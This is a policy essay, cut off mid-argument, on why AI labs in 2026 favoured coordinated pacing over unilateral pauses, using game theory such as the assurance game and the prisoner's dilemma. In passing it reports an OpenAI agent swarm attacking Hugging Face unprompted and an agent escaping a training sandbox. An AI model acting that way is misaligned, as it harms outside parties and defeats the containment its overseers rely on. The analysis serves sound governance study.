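# The assurance problem in AI labs' preference for coordinated over unilateral pauses

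## What the labs have said about pausing alone and pausing together

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In late 2026 the American frontier labs are usually taken to be OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, which makes the Grok models). For some years, critics have asked such companies to stop. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month halt to the training of the most powerful systems, but no lab took it up. During 2026 several lab leaders came to think AI was advancing too fast, but few of them offered to stop alone. They usually answer that a stop would do much good only if their rivals stopped too. Every rival can give the same answer, so perhaps none will ever stop first.

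### Pausing, pacing and promising

A training run is the process that produces a model. Thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's internal numbers, usually over weeks or months, until it performs well. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns patterns from very large collections of data. In later stages it learns to follow instructions, use tools and solve problems. Training runs are the obvious thing to stop because they produce most new capability. But researchers at a lab that halts training can still use its finished models to write code and run experiments for the next one. Using AI systems to build more capable successors, which speeds up further progress, is called recursive self-improvement.

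Here, a pause means temporarily stopping the training or use of more capable models, or a named part of that work. Pacing means slowing capability improvements without stopping training. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The difference is easy to lose in news coverage. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported an endorsement of a slower pace, but someone who saw only the headline could think the CEOs had endorsed a pause.

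In a unilateral pause, one lab pauses regardless of what the others do. In a coordinated pause, several labs pause under a shared understanding or agreement. A capability-triggered pause starts when a lab's own model crosses a danger threshold. For instance, a lab might promise to stop once a model can carry out most of the steps needed to copy itself onto other computers, and to resume once the lab can show that the risk is under control. A conditional pledge is a promise to pause or slow down if named others do too.

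Writers on AI safety forums often call a capability-triggered pause a "conditional pause", which is easy to confuse with a conditional pledge. A conditional pledge depends on what the lab's rivals do, while a capability-triggered pause depends on a test result from the lab's own model, so the lab can keep its promise without considering its rivals.

### The coordination reply

When critics ask a lab to pause, one reply is that it would stop if the others did, but stopping alone would not help. This argument is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. Suppose several labs are within a few months of one another. By this argument, if one stops, the others keep training, and the dangerous capability arrives almost as soon as it would have anyway. A lab that stops out of caution is probably one of the more careful ones, so the lead passes to companies that take fewer precautions. The lab that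 stopped also loses revenue, and with it the chips and researchers it needs to study the most capable models, as well as some of its influence over the rest of the industry.

The argument depends on how close the race is. It is strongest when the labs are running level, because a lab far ahead of the field would slow the frontier by stopping, and a lab well behind has no lead to hand over. The argument also assumes that the lab making it is the careful one, which every lab can believe of itself, though they can't all be right.

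Suppose every lab means what it says. Each would rather all of them stop than all of them race, but would rather race than stop alone. What a lab does then depends on what it expects the others to do. If each doubts that the others will stop, they all carry on, although they would all prefer a joint pause. This is the assurance problem, which game theorists also call the stag hunt. It can arise even if nobody is greedy or dishonest. Persuading the labs that AI is dangerous won't solve it, because they may already agree about the danger and lack only a reason to trust one another.

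Whether the labs face an assurance problem depends on what they want, and the best public evidence of that is what their leaders have said.

### January to July 2026

The clearest statement that a lab leader would back a coordinated pause came from Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, in an interview with Emily Chang of Bloomberg at Davos. Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026) dates the interview to 20 January. Chang asked whether he would advocate pausing the development of bigger models, so that regulation and society could catch up, if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause too. "I think so," he said. He added that he had long hoped the best researchers would take the final steps toward artificial general intelligence together, in an international body like CERN, the European physics laboratory.

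New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange from the journalist Robert Wright's newsletter. Safety advocates had applauded Hassabis online, but Wright thought the remark was easy to make, since no one expected the other companies to agree any time soon. Hassabis's next comments rather support Wright. He said a pause "kind of needs international collaboration", and that if one company, one nation or even the West decided on it, "it's no use unless the whole world agrees". That is a much harder condition to meet than Chang's, which was that the rival companies stop, although Hassabis immediately softened it to agreement on "some kind of minimum standards". It is hard to tell from this what would be enough for him.

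Amodei took a harder line in an essay of the same month, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable". If every company in the democracies stopped, by mutual agreement or by decree, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going". Given the economic and military value of the technology and the "lack of any meaningful enforcement mechanism", he could not see how anyone would convince them to stop. Hassabis wanted a pause if the others would join, whereas Amodei held that authoritarian countries never would. His claim was a forecast about negotiations that had not taken place, and he did not hold to all of it, since by September he was arguing for a slowdown himself.

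In February Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. Earlier versions contained a capability-triggered pause, under which Anthropic would stop developing a model if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0, Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This makes some sense, since a lab with a comfortable lead can stop for a while and still be ahead when it resumes. But it exempts Anthropic from pausing when the race is tight, which is when labs are most tempted to cut corners.

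Anthropic sounded more open in June. Its paper on recursive self-improvement, *When AI builds itself*, argued that the world should have the option to slow down. On The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in *The God We Deserve*, Wright credited Anthropic with finally signalling that a slowdown might be necessary, but complained that the company offered only to begin researching how to carry one out. "Surely this isn't the first time it's occurred to you," he said. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes what appears to be the same proposal as a mechanism to enforce and monitor an optional pause, and still calls it a "throwaway response". Wright's narrower reading seems more likely, because a month later Anthropic's leaders signed a statement that the tools needed for a slowdown did not exist.

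The statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had 1,171 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies by 29 July. The signatories wrote that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research, and that the world lacks the means to slow it deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark signed. So did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Mark Chen, its chief research officer; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist at Meta AI; and Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

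The statement asks the government for the ability to slow down, but does not call for anyone to use it yet. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed it but wanted more from the companies. He commented that he would like to see labs "start designing these mechanisms voluntarily, even before the USG gets involved" (USG being the US government). One reason he gave for signing was that the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Common knowledge is central to the assurance problem, and it requires each lab to know that the others think so too, and to know that the others know it. More than a thousand public signatures help with that, but they are weaker evidence of what any company would do, since signatories wrote their comments in a personal capacity. Leo Gao of OpenAI described the problem more bleakly, commenting that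 "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

In July, Hassabis proposed that the United States set up a standards body to receive new models 30 days before launch, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*. If major risks came to light, frontier labs could then coordinate a "slowdown". This is more concrete than his answer at Davos because it identifies an event that might trigger a joint slowdown and a body that would detect it. The proposal left open whether Google DeepMind would slow down if only some of the other labs did.

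### September: agreement on pacing

In September the argument moved from whether to slow down to how. Pachocki published an essay, "An Alien Mind", on 6 September, and Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, reported Pachocki's view that no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) adds that he favoured voluntary slowdowns until the labs had common safety standards. He therefore saw the absence of an agreement as a reason to go slower in the meantime, whereas in the coordination reply it is a reason to carry on.

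Days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the subject with his staff. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* reports him saying that OpenAI may slow down and will seek coordination with other labs, with antitrust law as a likely obstacle. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, describes the idea as a voluntary safety pause that OpenAI might coordinate with its rivals. Both are second-hand accounts of an internal meeting, and "pause" may well be the reporter's word. In both, Altman was exploring an idea and had not yet made anyone an offer.

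Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on 12 September. He said he had changed his mind for two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, as models did more of the work of building their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He thought calls for a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how dangerous models would behave. With current models, he argued, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

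Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier lab would take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access to its systems and staff as an employee. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators whatever the other labs did, but made no such commitment to slow down. Slowing down was part of the second step, which Amodei said needed the whole industry and, for some forms of coordination, government support.

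By Berkowitz's count, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More* quotes Altman as writing, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He promised to match the commitment on evaluators but was careful about the rest. In the Associated Press report that the Los Angeles Times ran as *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, he explained that pacing does not mean stopping and that progress would remain rapid, "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be". He also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, which removes one of the standard excuses for waiting, at least for the things a company can do by itself.

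Hassabis wrote that "the details need working through, but the direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He also pointed to his own proposal for a standards body. Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026).

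These men were agreeing about pacing, and Amodei treated a pause as the extreme case. According to the Associated Press, he ranked possible agreements between governments by difficulty. He considered a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. The hardest would be "full pacing, or even 'pause'", under which governments would substantially limit the overall rate of AI development.

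### October and November: limits without a stop

In mid-October, Altman described to his staff three ways the AI race might end. Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026), drawing on a report in The Information, says the first was an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy, which Altman reportedly favoured. The second was a merger of the leading labs on the model of CERN. The third, which he called terrible, was a single developer getting so far ahead that it could cut its rivals off from chips. OpenAI planned to decide within a year which path to back. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted a reality check on how hard it would be to get every frontier developer to agree on a method. Since OpenAI had not yet chosen a form of coordination, it is unlikely to have said what it would do under one.

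OpenAI made a more specific proposal on 22 November, when Pachocki published an essay calling for common limits on capability that developers would commit not to cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. Developers would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he did not say where the initial limit should sit or when it might start. Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

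OpenAI's fullest statement came on 30 November, when Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future, and called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make". This commitment does not depend on what other labs do, but it would bind OpenAI only if OpenAI itself concluded that it was about to lose control. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post leaves open what the first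 limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, and what would happen if one did not.

Altman and Brockman argued that without shared rules, cautious labs get left behind, which is a mild form of the coordination reply. They cited OpenAI's own experience as evidence. In September it had paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and the company says it did so "at a real competitive cost". According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they also said that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs follow comparable standards. Altman had made a similar complaint in a 19 November interview, covered in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

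The September pause shows that a lab will stop part of its work alone when the fault is in its own systems, so the argument against unilateral pauses applies at most to pauses meant to slow the whole field. And if OpenAI does not know how careful its rivals are, it can't be sure that pausing would give the lead to someone less careful. The labs' ignorance of one another is a good argument for building ways to check, but a weaker one for carrying on until those exist.

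Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) on the same day as the OpenAI post. He asked for legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He also announced steps that Anthropic would take alone, including a delay of at least six weeks to the pretraining of its next model (Landymore, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, 2026). He argued that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely.

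"Undesirable" is the more important word. In January, Amodei had objected that a stop could not work. That obstacle would disappear if everyone, including China, agreed to stop and could prove it, and so would the worry about authoritarian states developing advanced AI first. His other two reasons would remain, and someone who holds them may not want a coordinated pause even when it is on offer. The assurance problem describes only people who do want one. For Anthropic, it therefore applies to pacing, where Amodei plainly would like his rivals to join him.

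He did add that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He was referring to his belief that AI can be built safely, and he did not mention rivals. Read literally, this promises a unilateral pause, which seems to conflict with a policy that no longer promises one unless Anthropic has a significant lead. The two may be consistent if the policy covers gaps in the safeguards for a particular model and his statement covers giving up on safe development altogether. Either way, Anthropic decides for itself whether the condition is met.

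Amodei's essay also argues for staying in front. He wants a "Race to the Top", in which careful companies draw others into better habits by competing for staff and customers, and he thinks this works better for the leading company. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that the method still works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses both concessions against him. In his view, Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so draws others into both races. If a careful lab keeps some influence after losing the lead, it gives up less by slowing than the coordination reply assumes, though neither writer estimates how much less.

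### Who has promised what

By early December 2026, none of the five labs had publicly promised to pause or slow down if named others did the same.

**Google DeepMind** comes closest to committing to a coordinated pause. When Chang asked Hassabis whether he would advocate for a pause, he said he would favour a coordinated one, but he did not promise that his lab would stop. Since then he has backed pacing and a standards body through which labs could coordinate a slowdown.

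**OpenAI** has backed only pacing. It has proposed shared limits and has paused alone to deal with its own problems, but it has not said it will stop at a given point if certain rivals do the same.

**Anthropic** has also backed only pacing, and it is the only one of the five labs whose chief executive has argued against a pause as such. Its firm commitments, on embedded evaluators and on delaying its own next model, do not depend on other labs.

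**SpaceXAI** counts as backing pacing on the strength of Musk's endorsement, which is thin evidence for what the company would do.

**Meta** has not committed to pausing alone or together with other labs. Several of its senior researchers signed the July statement, but Infobae reports that Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia oppose the standards body that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning, arguing that it would shield the three largest labs from smaller competitors. A lab that pledges to slow down once every other frontier lab does would therefore have to wait for Meta too.

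## When "I will if you will" leaves everyone racing

A lab that would pause if its rivals did still has to guess whether they will. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to work out how confident the lab needs to be. Sometimes no amount of confidence is enough, because the lab would do better by racing even if it knew that everyone else had stopped. Such a lab can make the same public statements as one that sincerely would pause if its rivals did.

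### Four outcomes and three games

Suppose there are two labs, and each either pauses or races, meaning it continues at full speed. For one of them, the result is worth a if both pause, b if it pauses alone, c if it races while the other pauses, and d if both race. These values cover everything the lab cares about, including profit, influence and the chance of a catastrophe. Their order determines which game the labs are playing.

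| Game | Order of values | a (both pause) | b (pause alone) | c (race alone) | d (both race) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | a > c and d > b | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | c > a > d > b | 4 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Deadlock | c > d > a > b | 2 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

All these payoffs are illustrative, since nobody has measured what a pause is worth to a lab.

In the assurance game, each lab does best by copying the other. A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone. This game has two, one in which both labs pause and one in which both race, and labs with an assurance problem are stuck in the second. The game is also called the stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* about hunters lying in wait for a stag that they can catch only together. If one leaves to catch a passing hare, the others go hungry.

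In a prisoner's dilemma, both labs prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each does better by racing whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to race. In deadlock, each lab also does better by racing whatever the other does, but both prefer a joint race to a joint pause. In that case they have no coordination problem to solve, although the public might have good reason to want them to stop.

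The economist Amartya Sen distinguished the assurance game from the prisoner's dilemma in 1967, while writing about saving for future generations. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone is tempted to break an agreement, so it needs enforcement, whereas people in an assurance game will do their part once they are sure the others will do theirs.

### How confident a lab has to be

Let p be the probability, in the lab's view, that its rival will pause. On average, pausing is worth pa + (1 − p)b and racing is worth pc + (1 − p)d. Pausing is the better bet when p(a − c) is greater than (1 − p)(d − b), that is, when p is above

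p* = (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b)).

Here d − b is what the lab loses if it pauses and the rival races, and a − c is what it loses if it races and the rival pauses. The larger d − b is relative to a − c, the more confident the lab must be that the rival will pause for pausing to be its better choice. If c is greater than a, as in a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock, the lab does better by racing even if it is certain the rival will pause.

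With the assurance payoffs in the table, p* is 2 / (1 + 2), or two thirds. A lab that thinks its rival has a 50% chance of pausing expects a payoff of 2 from pausing and 2.5 from racing, so it races, although it would much rather that both paused.

More rivals make this harder, and each of the five American frontier labs has four. Suppose a pause works only if all of them join, so that a single holdout leaves a pausing lab no better off than pausing alone would. Pausing is then worthwhile only if the chance that all four rivals pause is at least two thirds. If they decide independently, each must be about 90% likely to pause, because 0.9⁴ is about 0.66. If each is 80% likely to pause, the chance that all four do is only 41%.

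Both assumptions are probably too severe. A pause by three or four labs might be worth something, and the labs don't decide independently, since they see the same accidents and read the same statements. If all four rivals were certain to move together, two thirds would again be enough. So a public agreement can help by tying the labs' decisions together, even if it doesn't change any lab's preferences.

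Early detection of cheating could also change the payoffs. A lab that found itself pausing alone could start again before it had lost much. Suppose this raises b from 0 to 1. Then p* falls to 1/2, and each of the four rivals needs to be about 84% likely to pause. Early detection would also remove much of the cheating lab's head start. If that lowers c from 3 to 2 as well, p* falls to 1/3, and each rival needs to be only about 76% likely to pause.

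Fear of AI works differently because a disaster caused by one lab would probably harm all of them. A greater danger therefore lowers b, c and d together, but not a. Taking one point off each of the three in the original example also brings p* down to 1/2, but only because racing alone is less attractive. The loss from pausing alone, d − b, stays the same. The exception is when two racing labs are far more dangerous than one, because d then falls faster than b. If d falls below b, a lab should pause whatever its rival does.

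Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, used the same four letters and the same condition in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) to study whether companies would invest enough in safety, which included being willing to delay or abandon a system. They listed five things that make cooperation more likely: more trust, a larger shared gain from cooperating, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from exploiting someone else's cooperation, and a larger shared loss if nobody cooperates. In the formula, trust is p, and the others are changes to a, b, c and d. Trust also depends on the payoffs, because a lab has more reason to trust a rival that it knows has little to gain by cheating.

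### Why the worse outcome can be the safer choice

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten named two ways an equilibrium can be attractive. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it is better for everyone than the alternative. It is risk-dominant if players would choose it when they thought the others' possible choices were equally likely. In the assurance example, a joint pause is payoff-dominant because it gives each lab 4 instead of 2, but racing is risk-dominant because p* is above one half. When early detection raises b to 1, p* is exactly one half and neither equilibrium is risk-dominant.

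Harsanyi and Selten held that rational players would settle on the better outcome, but in 1995 Harsanyi came to think that risk should decide the choice. Later models of large populations, in which players mostly choose the best response to what others have been doing but sometimes make mistakes, also tend to reach the risk-dominant equilibrium, though some models in which players imitate success do not. These results carry over poorly to five labs whose leaders know one another, because the modeled populations are large and anonymous. Still, they are a reason not to assume that the labs will pause just because they would all be better off.

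### Which game the labs are in

Lab leaders' statements are weak evidence here. In all three games in the table, a racing lab gains if its rival stops, so it has a reason to speak in favor of a joint pause whether or not it would take part.

The most common argument against pausing doesn't settle which game the labs are in either. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, as warning that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". If that is right, pausing alone is worse than racing together (d > b), but this is true in every game in the table. The game depends on whether a lab would rather join a pause than exploit it (a against c), and whether it would rather everyone paused than everyone raced (a against d).

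Askell and colleagues believed that many AI companies would prefer risk levels closer to what is best for society, which suggests that a is greater than d. They left open how a compares with c. The standard definition of a collective action problem requires that each person does better by not cooperating "regardless of what others do", as in a prisoner's dilemma. Askell and colleagues replaced that phrase with "given what we expect others will do", so that their account also covers the assurance game.

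Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks people exaggerate how hard it would be to coordinate a pause. In *An easy coordination problem?* (Grace, 2026), she pointed out that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say AI poses a huge risk, and asked whether anyone really thinks a pause would fail if the four of them met and decided on one. As for China, she asked whether none of them had its leader's phone number, or whether they had nothing he wanted. In effect, she is saying that the labs are in an assurance game and have made little effort to get out of it.

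Her April post now looks half right. The September endorsements suggest that agreeing in public was as easy as she thought, but none of the four companies then made a conditional pledge. The chief executives also have less freedom than her question implies, because their power depends on investors and staff who expect progress. Some of them may also want a joint pause less than they say. Her list also left out Mark Zuckerberg of Meta.

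Others think that a lab does better by racing whatever its rivals do. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, an American policy research organisation, adopted that framing. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper written with the help of AI, argued that AI development is a "structural tragedy" in which each actor gains by defecting and enforcement is very hard. He expects governing transformative AI to be far harder than controlling nuclear weapons was. As evidence that competition overwhelms restraint, he cited the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. But labs mostly want to stay ahead of each other, while armies at war want to hurt each other, and it is disputed whether a lab would gain by continuing to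 race after its rivals had stopped.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) tried to show that the race to AGI is not a prisoner's dilemma by revising the payoffs. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best humans at every cognitive task.) It first assigned payoffs to the view that nations should race, with 3 for mutual restraint, 4 for racing alone, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. It then lowered the mutual race to 1 because a race would raise several catastrophic risks, including nuclear war, and lowered racing alone to 3 because a winner might not gain the power to dominate everyone else. It concluded that racing was no longer the dominant strategy.

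Their payoffs do not produce an assurance game. Racing alone is exactly as good as mutual restraint, so a − c is zero and p* is 1. A country certain that its rival would hold back would be indifferent between racing and holding back, and a country with any doubt would do better to race. An assurance game requires racing alone to be worse than mutual restraint, even if only slightly. They do mention that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory, which is a reason to think racing alone is worse, but they leave it out of their payoffs.

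Their point about China is more useful. They cite research finding that neither public rhetoric nor public evidence on investment shows China racing to AGI, and they argue that a country that races is likely to convince its rival to race too. That makes p depend partly on the country's own actions. Their evidence dates from 2025, and China's position may have changed since.

A joint pause by American labs would be worth less if Chinese labs carried on. Lowering the payoff a from 4 to 3.5 in the original example, with the other payoffs unchanged, raises p* from two thirds to 80%. With four rivals, each would have to be about 95% likely to pause. So even if Chinese labs did carry on, the American labs could still be in an assurance game with one another, though a harder one.

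Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accepted the premises of those who favour a race but drew the opposite conclusion. They argued that if superintelligence would give one state a decisive military advantage, a race to build it makes great-power war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy more likely. States that care most about survival would then face a "trust dilemma", another name for the assurance game. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also found that adding cumulative catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

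### How much danger it takes

Roussel and colleagues model two states that each either race to superintelligence, with a 15% chance of catastrophe, or pause to make it safe. They set the benefit of winning safely at 1 and measure the harm of a catastrophe on the same scale. For two equally matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with the lower of the model's two settings for technological uncertainty, their formulas give a prisoner's dilemma if the harm is below about 1.6 and an assurance game if it is between about 1.6 and 8.9. Above that, each state should pause whatever the other does. If the loser still gets 30% of the winner's benefit, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

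People who fear that superintelligence could cause human extinction probably think extinction would be more than nine times as bad as winning would be good. In this model, they should want their own country to stop even if its rival doesn't. The coordination reply therefore works only if the danger is great enough to make a joint pause worthwhile but not great enough to make pausing alone worthwhile too. The exact figures depend heavily on the 15% and on treating the race as a single decision, and the paper has not had peer review. Uneven rivals may also behave differently in the model. In the scenario Roussel and colleagues call "subversion", the leader is frightened enough to pause, while the laggard sees a chance to overtake and races.

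Their players are states, whereas *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms, a closer match to the labs. Each firm continuously chooses how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research improves at a steady rate below full speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pacing in this model means moving no faster than safety research.

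They found that the result depends on how high the risk is, with two cutoffs. Below the lower one, both firms make more by racing together than by pacing together, so they are in deadlock. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria and both firms prefer pacing, as in an assurance game. Above the upper cutoff, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does. Faster safety research and more patience both make pacing easier to sustain.

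In one of their examples, the risk is just below the upper cutoff and one firm is slightly ahead. If that firm races from the start, its payoff is 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profits. If it slows until its rival catches up, and the rival then keeps racing, its payoff is 0.3396, about 1.5% less. That loss is enough to deter a firm that is certain its rival will race, but a firm that saw even a modest chance of its rival slowing down in return might well try. The parameters are illustrative, and a real lab could lose much more. But the example shows that going first is not always ruinous, although the coordination reply tends to imply that it is.

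Fudenberg and Koh also considered what happens if each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. Between the cutoffs, pacing then survives only if the delay is short enough. If it is longer, each firm can build a profitable lead before the other notices, so they face something like a prisoner's dilemma even though both still prefer pacing. Whether the labs are in an assurance game therefore depends partly on how well they can observe one another's progress, which they can improve.

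Two labs may also be in a deadlock, where both prefer racing to a mutual pause, but this can depend on the period considered. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which players choose safe or unsafe development in each round. Each earns 1 if both play safe and 2 if both play unsafe, so in any single round both are better off with unsafe development. But unsafe players also build up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe earn 59 each on average, while two who are always unsafe earn 68 multiplied by the chance that they avoid disaster. If the risk of disaster is above about 13%, both do better by always playing safe. Similarly, a lab may think it prefers racing if it judges each quarter separately, but not if it considers the whole race.

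The temptation to race alone depends mostly on how much a lead is worth. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models several competing labs and finds that impatience and indifference to the harm done to others only partly explain how fast they race. Competition for the prize explains the rest. In the model, if every lab published its discoveries immediately, so that nobody could hold a lead, the labs would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. The paper sets the strength of competition so that racing labs use half their computing power for research. It therefore shows how strong competition would need to be to produce that result, but does not measure how strong it is.

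The assurance game seems the most plausible reading of pacing among the American labs. Their leaders have endorsed pacing, their fear of disaster rose after this year's accidents, and they will deal with one another many times. The main reason to doubt this reading is that the labs cannot yet see much of what the others are doing. The reading is less clear for a full pause, because Amodei has called one undesirable and may prefer a slower race to a joint stop. Some labs may also be in an assurance game while others are in deadlock.

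### What each game would require

If the labs are in an assurance game, each will stop if it has good enough reason to believe that the others will. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish verification, which shows each side whether the other is complying, from enforcement, which penalizes those that don't. Verification is enough in an assurance game, because no lab wants to break a pause that all the others are keeping.

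In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab would keep racing even if it were certain that its rivals had stopped, so a pause requires a change in the payoffs. With the numbers in the table, a penalty worth 2 for racing while the other side pauses would lower c from 5 to 3 and turn the game into the assurance game above it. Each lab would still need to be two thirds confident that the other would pause, but that confidence would now be enough for it to pause too.

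Repeated dealings can do the same without a formal penalty. The philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out that a prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt if the players expect to meet again and will stop cooperating with anyone who cheats them. Suppose that after each round there is an 80% chance of another, and that each lab either always races or pauses until the other races and then races for good. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs in the table, two labs that pause can expect a total of 20 each, and two that always race can expect 10 each. If one pauses and the other always races, the racer can expect 13 and the pauser 8. Now p* is only 2/9, so a lab should pause even if it thinks there is a 70% chance that its rival will race.

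With these payoffs, the threat of future racing no longer deters labs from racing now if the chance of another round falls below a third. Askell and colleagues warned that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a game played only once, which would weaken the incentive to cooperate. If recursive self-improvement gave one lab a lead its rivals couldn't close, they would have no later round in which to punish it. Labs may therefore find it easier to agree on a pause now than later, when they feel they need one most.

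Askell and colleagues also observed that anything that solves a prisoner's dilemma would solve a stag hunt too, but not the other way round. Anyone unsure which game the labs are in would therefore be safer building enforcement than relying on trust. But enforcement is harder to arrange, and labs that needed only reassurance might wait years for it.

A lab's claim that it would stop if the others did is true in an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, it is true only if the lab means that it would accept an agreement binding everyone, itself included, because without one it would keep racing after the others stopped. In deadlock the claim is false, because the lab would keep racing if its rivals stopped and would prefer to have no binding agreement. The lab can still say that it is waiting for the others, and nobody can show otherwise until someone offers it a binding pause.

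## What a promise to pause "if others do" must contain

Suppose two labs each promise to pause if the other pauses. Both keep their word if both pause, but they also keep it if neither does, because the condition in each promise hasn't been met. A lab can break such a promise only by continuing to race after its rival has stopped. Since neither has agreed to stop first, two honest labs could make these promises and still be racing years later.

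If each lab believed the other's promise, either could pause first and expect its rival to follow. But each would rather the other took the risk of going first, and the promises don't determine which lab should. A pledge can start a pause only if its condition can be met before anyone pauses.

### Who goes first

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how a group can fail to act even though most of its members are willing. He gave each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. At that number, the benefits of joining in begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person.

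The main example in Granovetter's "Threshold Models of Collective Behavior" is a crowd of 100 people in a square. One of them will riot even if nobody else does, one will riot after seeing one other person do it, one after seeing two, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the next joins in, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person who needed to see one rioter is replaced with someone who needs to see two, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper reader would think one was full of radicals and the other of respectable people.

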